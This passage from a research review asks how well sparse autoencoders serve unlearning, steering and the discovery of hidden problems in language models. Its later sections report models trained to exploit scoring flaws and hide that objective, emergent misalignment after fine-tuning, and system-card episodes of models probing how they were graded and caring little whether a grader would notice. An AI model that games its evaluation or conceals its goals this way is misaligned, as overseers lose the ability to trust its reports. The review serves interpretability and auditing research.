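SAEBench instead keeps the method the same and changes the SAE. For each SAE, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 versions of ungated clamping, varying the cutoff for firing on retain text, the number of latents and the strength of the clamp. They discard versions that lower MMLU accuracy to 99% or less and take the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses the same task but subtracts this accuracy from 1, so a higher score means more forgetting.

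Loss recovered predicts these scores poorly, since ReLU SAEs did about as well as the other designs even though ReLU SAEs reconstruct poorly. Layer mattered much more than width in the Gemma Scope SAEs. SAEs at the last layers tested, 19 in Gemma-2-2B and 31 in Gemma-2-9B, scored near zero at every width from 16,000 to a million latents. Wang and colleagues also found the strongest forgetting at layer 3 and progressively less in deeper layers.

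Results from Ghosh and colleagues give a more detailed picture of L0 and training:

| L0 | Training tokens | Loss recovered | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 million | 0.980 | 0.048 |
| 81 | 50 million | 0.987 | 0.102 |
| 81 | 500 million | 0.990 | 0.168 |
| 160 | 5 million | 0.987 | 0.015 |
| 162 | 500 million | 0.992 | 0.084 |

At a given L0, more training improved both loss recovered and unlearning. But the SAE with the highest loss recovered scored only half as high on unlearning as the best SAE, which had a lower L0. This comparison covers only five SAEs, and Chanin's audit of SAEBench did not measure how noisy the unlearning score is.

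All five scores are also low, with even the best SAE making the model miss only about 17% of the questions it had reliably answered. In Muhamed and colleagues' biology test, which also required MMLU accuracy of at least 99%, the model missed 41% of such questions with ungated clamping and 70% with Guardrails. Adding the gate and choosing latents differently therefore changed the result by more than the difference between the best and worst SAEs in the table.

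Unlearning can only be measured on questions the model could answer beforehand. SAEBench uses only one test set because Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the other unlearning tests. In Muhamed and colleagues' filtering, the chat version reliably answered 522 of the 1,273 biology questions but only 275 of the 1,987 on cybersecurity.

### Does a wider dictionary help?

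The most direct test of width is in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, November 2026). The researchers taught four small language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time. They trained ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer and weakened the latents most specific to the chosen author. They measured selectivity, the rise in loss on questions about that author divided by the rise on questions about the others.

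| Language model | Selectivity, 4,000 latents | Selectivity, 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries helped in the three larger models but not in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps when it separates the latents active on the chosen author from those active on the other authors. The overlap generally fell in the larger models as the dictionaries widened. But in Llama it barely changed between 16,000 and 64,000 latents, even though selectivity rose from 4.35 to 6.06.

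Better reconstruction might explain part of the gain. Hatua and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's modified reconstruction and compare the result with the original model, so reconstruction error raises the loss on both the chosen author and the others. Suppose weakening the latents adds 0.4 to the loss on the chosen author and 0.1 to the loss on the others, and reconstruction error adds 0.2 to each. Selectivity is then 0.6/0.3, or 2. If a wider SAE cuts the reconstruction error's contribution to 0.05, selectivity rises to 0.45/0.15, or 3, even though the latents are no more specific. Comparing each result with the same SAE's unmodified reconstruction would separate the two effects.

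### What a lower WMDP score can hide

A model can also fail a multiple-choice test because it has stopped answering properly. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They fine-tuned it to shrink its activations along 64 directions in each of three layers, and compared latents chosen from forget text with two random controls:

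| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Directions of random latents | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Directions of chosen latents | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing random directions produced about two-thirds of the drop that suppressing the chosen latents did. Suppressing the chosen latents caused more forgetting but also more damage, and the trade-off between the two was not consistently better across a range of strengths. When 100 of the cybersecurity questions were posed as requests for written answers, the model with the chosen latents suppressed returned nothing 91% of the time, and the model with random directions suppressed returned nothing 90% of the time. Unlearning studies should therefore include a random control and check written answers as well as multiple-choice scores.

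The WMDP biology questions are also flawed, because some of the "knowledge" they measure is skill at taking tests. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of them. Gemma 2B reliably answered 172 of the questions, and it still reliably chose the right option for 39 of those when given only the answer options.

Multiple-choice scores can also understate a change in behaviour. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced one model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse and still had access to the facts.

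Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that clamping leaves the knowledge in the weights, but they say it may still prevent harmful outputs when users can reach the model only through a company's interface. Anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp, and *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that nearly all the suppressed answers it tested remained recoverable even with the clamp in place. Other unlearning methods also remove knowledge incompletely. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when developers compress the model to 4-bit weights.

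### Are the comparisons fair?

RMU's results vary so much between papers that a win over it is hard to interpret. RMU removed about 83% of Gemma's advantage over guessing on WMDP-Cyber in Wang and colleagues' test, but only about 16% in Muhamed and colleagues' test on the same model. The second test counts only questions the model reliably answered, which may explain part of the gap. Muhamed and colleagues also used a learning rate one-tenth as high and rejected settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 1%. They searched more combinations of settings for RMU (up to 280) than for Guardrails (48), but kept the learning rate fixed.

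Ungated SAE methods also vary in how much they harm general performance. With Muhamed and colleagues' settings, clamping preserved 99% of MMLU accuracy. Wang and colleagues' version cut MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 35.8%, and the model scored zero on tests of truthfulness and mathematics. The steering formula they give adds a latent's direction whether or not the latent fires, which would explain damage on unrelated text.

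Muhamed and colleagues also left out a baseline that would show whether the gate needs an SAE. Dense probes usually classify text at least as well as SAE latents, so a probe could decide when to intervene. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) offers some evidence that other ways of intervening on activations can work. On Zephyr-7B, its method lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing any weights, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. A fair test would use the same model, intervention and false-alarm rate, and change only whether SAE latents or a dense probe controls the gate.

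## Does a more interpretable SAE steer a model better?

A more interpretable SAE tends to steer a model slightly better, but the tendency is too weak to help much in choosing an SAE. The most direct test so far compared 90 SAEs, and in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher autointerp score steered better. Choosing latents by their effect on the model's output seems to matter more.

### How AxBench scores steering

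To steer with a latent, a researcher adds its direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $m_i$ is its highest observed activation, and the steering factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering adds the scaled direction whether or not the latent would have fired, unlike the clamping in unlearning experiments.

The usual test is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced in January 2025. It gives the model an ordinary instruction while steering it towards a concept. A judging model then rates the reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0:

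$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Two replies in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study that uses the same scoring, show the effect of this formula. A model steered with an alcohol latent correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against drinking too much. The reply got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. Steered with a China latent, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its score was 0.

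Stronger steering makes a model worse at following instructions. So for each concept, AxBench tries 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then scores the best strength on five other instructions.

### Prompting and simple baselines

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a matching latent. The table shows average steering scores, along with how well each method detected the same concepts in text:

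| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
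| Direction of a dense probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered far better than the other methods, as one might expect with models trained to follow prompts. The SAE latents also steered worse than a simple difference between averages. Replacing each latent with the one that best detected the concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The dense probe was among the best detectors, yet it steered worse than the SAE latents. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the automated descriptions, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

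Later work suggests SAEs can steer considerably better than this. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept only latents with a strong measured effect on the output. On Gemma-2-9B, these latents scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs at those layers, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA.

Unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the new study, so much of that improvement did not come from the filter. The study used a different judge and averaged the ratings across replies before taking the harmonic mean. On AxBench, two replies rated 2, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 2 would both score 0. Averaging their ratings first gives 1, 2, 1, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the LoRA figures cover all 500 concepts.

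Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the descriptions. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users had put on their posts in Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and kept the best matches. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though not as well as prompting. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

### Comparing 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE's autointerp score predicts how well it steers a model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) at six L0 values, all with about 16,000 latents. For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random and averaged their autointerp scores. They also steered the model with each latent towards that latent's automated description,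 and averaged the resulting AxBench scores to get the SAE's steering score.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the one with the higher autointerp score also has the higher steering score:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation $\tau$ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Without ties, the more interpretable SAE steers better in a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. That is about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ is 0.159 to 0.419, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

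The link was strongest at low L0:

| L0 | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 48% |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, drawn from all three language models. The intervals at 50 and 520 barely overlap, so some decline is likely, but its shape is unclear. The data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a weak positive one at 520, and with a moderate correlation in either direction at 820. The correlation also varied by SAE design, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for Gated, and these estimates are just as uncertain.

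L0 may produce part of the overall correlation. Autointerp scores usually fall as L0 rises. If steering also gets worse as L0 rises, SAEs with a low L0 will do better on both measures even if neither affects the other. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was only 0.165, which means the two measures ranked about 58% of pairs in the same order, and its interval included zero.

SAEs with better reconstruction tended to steer worse. The correlation with steering was −0.195 for explained variance and −0.243 for loss recovered, so the SAE with better reconstruction steered better in only about 40% of pairs. L0 could also explain this, since a higher L0 improves reconstruction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards reconstruction but not control over the output. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training SAEs with a different objective.

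Jørgensen and Hansen say their results conflict with the L0 pattern, because SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered no better than those with a higher L0. Both findings could be right, because the table above shows how well autointerp scores rank SAEs at each L0, not how well those SAEs steer.

### Firing and effect

An autointerp score depends on what makes a latent fire, which the encoder determines. Steering bypasses the encoder and adds the latent's direction, so the result depends on what the later layers do with that direction.

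Arad and colleagues measured the two sides separately. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes when converted directly into token scores. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on tokens from this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent after a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

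$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad \text{output score} = P_{after} - P_{before}$$

Suppose the best token on the list starts at rank 1,000 out of 100,000 with a probability of 0.0001. If amplifying the latent moves it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.6, the output score is about 0.6. If the token only reaches rank 500 with a probability of 0.0002, the score is about 0.0001.

One latent in Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Steering with another latent, which had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both measures.

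Wang and colleagues also found a latent for the symbol "pi" that had a perfect autointerp score and a steering score of 0. When they steered with only the most interpretable tenth of latents, steering scores fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. So even if more interpretable SAEs steer slightly better, picking the most interpretable latents within an SAE usually gives worse results.

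There is also a mathematical reason why firing patterns can't determine the effect of steering. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in ordinary text. A model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ then behave identically on all such text. But adding 1 to $x_2$ changes the output by 0 in the first model and by 5 in the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this for any score based only on activations and outputs from natural prompts.

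Anyone with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues found that, when ablating a latent had some effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, which probably explains many of their errors.

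Methods that steer with many latents at once have the same weakness. They usually rank latents by how differently each one fires on examples with and without the desired behaviour. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original top 100. Adding latents whose directions were similar to those of the top-ranked ones also improved steering, typically by one or two percentage points.

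Even a latent with a large effect may not push the model the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same latents in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that few had one consistent effect. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects than latents involved in copying or following a rule, whose effects depended on what the model had to copy. A copying or rule-following latent can be easy to interpret and important to the model's output but useless for steering towards a fixed concept.

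### Selecting latents by their effect

Wang and colleagues wondered whether ineffective latents were hiding a stronger link, so they looked for a way to remove them. Their measure, the change in token confidence, needs no list of tokens. They amplify one latent after a neutral phrase and compare the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{before} - \log p_{after}$$

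If the top probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60, $\Delta C$ is about −1.10. If it rises only to 0.21, $\Delta C$ is about −0.05, and the latent probably does little. Large changes in either direction count. The measure doesn't depend on which token became more likely, so a latent for hair would score equally well whether it made the model say "hair" or "the".

| Latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
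|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that selecting latents by token confidence is a 52.52% improvement over selecting them by output score. That number is the gap in percentage points between the two methods' gains over random latents, averaged across the three models. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, token confidence raised scores by 146.28% and output score raised them by 74.87%, a gap of 71.41 points. Dividing the token-confidence scores in the table by the output-score ones gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average.

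Even the 30% figure may be too high. For each SAE, the researchers formed several sets of latents with large changes in token confidence, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Some sets contained only one latent. Individual latents can score above 1.3, so the best of many small sets would beat the average even if the ranking were random. The researchers used sets of the same size for the output-score method, but this doesn't fully remove the advantage of choosing the best set after seeing the results.

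After this selection, the correlation between autointerp and steering fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224. The more interpretable SAE steered better in about 54% of pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering performance among the most effective latents.

I would expect a drop even if nothing about the underlying link had changed.

Autointerp might help mainly by separating latents that have an effect from latents that don't. Selection removes the latents with no effect, which narrows the range being compared. The autointerp score also still described 100 random latents from each SAE, while the steering score now came from a handful of selected ones. Averages over so few latents are noisy, and noise weakens a correlation. The paper's first version, from October 2025, instead correlated autointerp with the gain in steering score from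 selection. This biases the result towards a negative correlation, because SAEs that already steered well have a higher starting score to subtract.

### How far can we trust the weak correlation?

The 65% figure has its own problems, which bias it in different directions. Both scores depend on the same automated description. If the description is wrong, a judge can't use it to predict where the latent fires, and steering is unlikely to produce what it describes. This would create a positive correlation between the scores even if the latents themselves were equally good.

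Vague descriptions have the opposite effect. One latent, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an autointerp score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. The steered model wrote about The Body Shop planning to open a branch. Almost any sentence mentions an action or process, so the high score is weak evidence that the latent steered anything.

Each SAE was also tested on different concepts, because its 100 concepts came from its own latents. Suppose 10 of the 100 latents score 1.4 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.14. Drawing another 100 at random would typically shift this average by about 0.04. The averages for the five designs on the three models ranged only from 0.11 to 0.19, so chance could easily reorder similar SAEs, and the true correlation could be stronger than 0.298. Testing every SAE on the same concepts would be fairer and closer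 to what a user needs, which is a latent for a concept they already have in mind.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adds more noise. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies in their own AxBench tests that deserved a higher concept rating than the judge gave. When they steered with a latent for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased relative to people, though the students tended to give some higher ratings.

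Their results also suggest that autointerp may be a poor measure of interpretability for this purpose. Latents whose firing matched human tags steered better than random ones, even when they weren't selected by output score. The matching penalised latents both for firing on the wrong posts and for missing posts with the right tag, whereas autointerp largely fails to penalise misses. A stricter test of what a latent detects might therefore predict steering better than autointerp does.

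Finally, Wang and colleagues used only one layer near the middle of each model. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the first half of Gemma 2 mostly reflect the input, those in the last third mostly affect the output, and those in the middle tend to score low on both. The link between autointerp and steering could therefore be quite different in later layers.

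## Does any statistic predict whether an SAE will uncover an unknown problem?

Nobody has shown that any statistic predicts whether an SAE will uncover an unknown problem. Researchers have used SAEs to look for hidden behaviours in models and faults in datasets, with some success. But none of the studies below ran SAEs of different quality on the same problem. When researchers also tried methods without an SAE, those methods often did as well or better.

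### The case for SAEs

A probe can detect only what its developer has labelled. A developer worried about harmful intent can collect harmful and harmless prompts, but can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. An SAE is trained without labels, and a person can search its latents for anything odd.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs have a mixed record because they are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They have often lost to simple baselines in probing, steering and unlearning, where the user supplies the concept, but have done well in tasks where the goal is to find the concept. In one of the paper's examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and used a language model's descriptions of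 those latents as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, word sequences or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

"Unknown" has a fairly weak meaning here, since even a familiar concept such as surprise counts if the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the one that mattered. The researcher can also use engagement figures to identify the relevant latents, but someone checking a new model for unforeseen problems may have nothing equivalent.

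Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested surprise as a hypothesis, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so a latent that misses half of the surprising headlines may still lead to the right answer. This test can catch a wrong hypothesis, but if no latent fires on a concept, the concept never reaches the list of hypotheses, and no later step reveals the omission.

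In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks estimated that about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems. Marks saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put enough effort into creating the data.

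### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

That count doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. SAE-based methods at first looked like the best ones for this game, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. Marks took this as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. An auditor who has only the finished model can't search the training data.

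Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools much more systematically. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, separately with each of two methods, which made 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

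With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the target model's internals. The most effective one, which had the target continue raw text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

The SAE did help in one case. On a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompt-writing tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14. This model was also one of the 12 the researchers used to develop their tools, so the result may somewhat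 overstate the SAE's usefulness.

In another case, the SAE's output included relevant evidence, but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the "tool-to-agent gap". A more capable agent might have connected the latent to the cheating.

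*AuditBench* counts against the claim that SAEs excel at discovery, since the agent isn't told the concept in advance. It is weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because it tested only one SAE, made by Goodfire, in one way. The tool listed the 50 strongest latents on each token of 50 fixed prompts, then filtered out those that seemed uninformative. The tool did not compare the altered model with the original Llama, so latents that are always strong could keep one that had changed off the list.

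### Finding what fine-tuning changed

OpenAI researchers did make that comparison, and they had the clearest success. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by the increase in their average activation:

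$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i^{\,after}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i^{\,before}]$$

They selected 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most effective latent was tenth in the ranking. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm. This is a good example of what SAEs can add, because a developer worried about insecure code would probably not have thought to train a probe for sarcasm.

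However, the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour. To tell which latents mattered, they needed prompts that brought it out and a grader that recognised it. The ten latents ranked between 10th and 573rd, so someone who read only the first 100 descriptions would have seen four of them. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A careful reader might have suspected a problem, but would still have needed a way to test for it.

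The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, whereas the tests found no misalignment until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. But the researchers had already linked this latent to misalignment, so monitoring it was no longer a search for an unknown problem. The latent also activated fairly weakly in models fine-tuned on human-written text, even though some of these models gave incoherent and occasionally misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues think those answers have a different cause, which a monitor based on this latent alone would miss.

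They say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions would have, but they didn't measure this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results on four open-weight models, so the original finding doesn't depend on one particular SAE. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases.

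### SAEs in assessments before release

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described experiments with SAE latents and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described using them on a much larger scale to monitor training.

The team identified latents for a list of concepts that included reward hacking, deception and distress, and added others it had noticed in earlier investigations. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1%. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Removing these groups addresses the problem that made latents labelled "deception" poor lie detectors. Finally, people read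 the most concerning groups.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. In another, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug. It emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired as it considered this.

This process mostly used known concepts to find unknown episodes. Probes trained on the examples that identified the latents could have searched the same transcripts, and Anthropic does not say whether they would have found fewer problems. The results show that reviewers can use SAE latents to find transcripts worth reading, but they do not show that an SAE was necessary.

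By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, to analyze the model's internals. This method translates the activation at each token into a short description. In an expense-auditing task, the model counted one receipt twice, and the descriptions of its activations included "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The method doesn't require a list of concepts or a search through a dictionary, so it is an alternative to SAEs for discovering problems. However, its descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic's change of tool is weak evidence about which works better.

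### Debugging datasets

Faults in a dataset are easier to discover, because the labels show which latents to examine. While preparing their harmful-intent probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone, but thought other methods could plausibly have found it given more time.

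Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a simpler method can also uncover an unknown problem. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they found an SAE latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They then applied a logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too scored highest on punctuation.

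They also found labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent, from an SAE with a million latents, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences it fired on that were labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical, and logistic regression also identified such sentences. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 were wrong.

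On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy on the corrected dataset as a whole, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences with correct labels. It could still help to find errors, but someone using it would have more false alarms to check.

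SAEs still have some practical advantages over probes. Public SAEs often come with descriptions and examples for each latent, so a user can start looking immediately. An SAE can also show several differences between two classes separately, while a probe combines them into one direction. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in punctuation, length and topic, three latents might reveal all of these faults where a probe reveals only the largest.

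### Which statistics did the successful SAEs have?

The successful studies say little about the quality of their SAEs:

| Use | What the study says about the SAE | Comparison without an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o | 2.1 million latents, L0 of 64 | No measured comparison |
| Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview | Trained about two-thirds of the way through the model | No measured comparison |
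| *AuditBench* | Goodfire's public SAE, at layer 50 | Best tools did much better |
| Errors in CoLA | One million latents | Logistic regression found similar errors |

OpenAI's account gives detailed training settings but no explained variance, loss recovered or autointerp score. *AuditBench* tuned a filter on the SAE's output but kept the SAE fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared many SAEs on classification but didn't check whether a smaller dictionary would also have had a latent that exposed the CoLA errors. Two of these SAEs had a million latents or more, but nobody reported trying narrower ones on the same problem, so this doesn't show that width helps.

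### What discovery should require

Without experiments, one can only reason about which properties should matter. For an SAE to reveal an unknown problem, four things have to happen. The dictionary must contain a relevant latent, the latent must fire on the text examined, the search method must put it on a list short enough to read, and the reader must recognise what it means:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{fires}) \times P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{recognised})$$

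Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If they are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance of finding the problem is their product, 0.18. A perfect dictionary would raise this only to 0.225, while a search method that always listed the right latent would raise it to 0.36. In this example, a better SAE would help less than a better way of using the existing one. The cheating model in *AuditBench* is a real case of failure at the last step.

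Whether an SAE has a latent for an unknown problem depends on how well it covers rare concepts. Of the usual statistics, the number of live latents comes closest to measuring this, but it only limits how many concepts the dictionary can hold. Explained variance is a poor guide because an SAE can score well while missing most rare features. Using several SAEs might help, since different training runs find different latents. If each run had an independent 40% chance of learning a concept, at least one of three runs would learn it 78% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a concept too rare for one run may be too rare for all of them.

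None of the five summary statistics measures whether a latent fires when it should. The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues comes closest. Their results suggest a tradeoff, because wider dictionaries have room for more concepts but had latents with lower average sensitivity. An auditor can tolerate some misses if the problem appears in many transcripts, but a single miss is enough to hide a problem that appears in only one.

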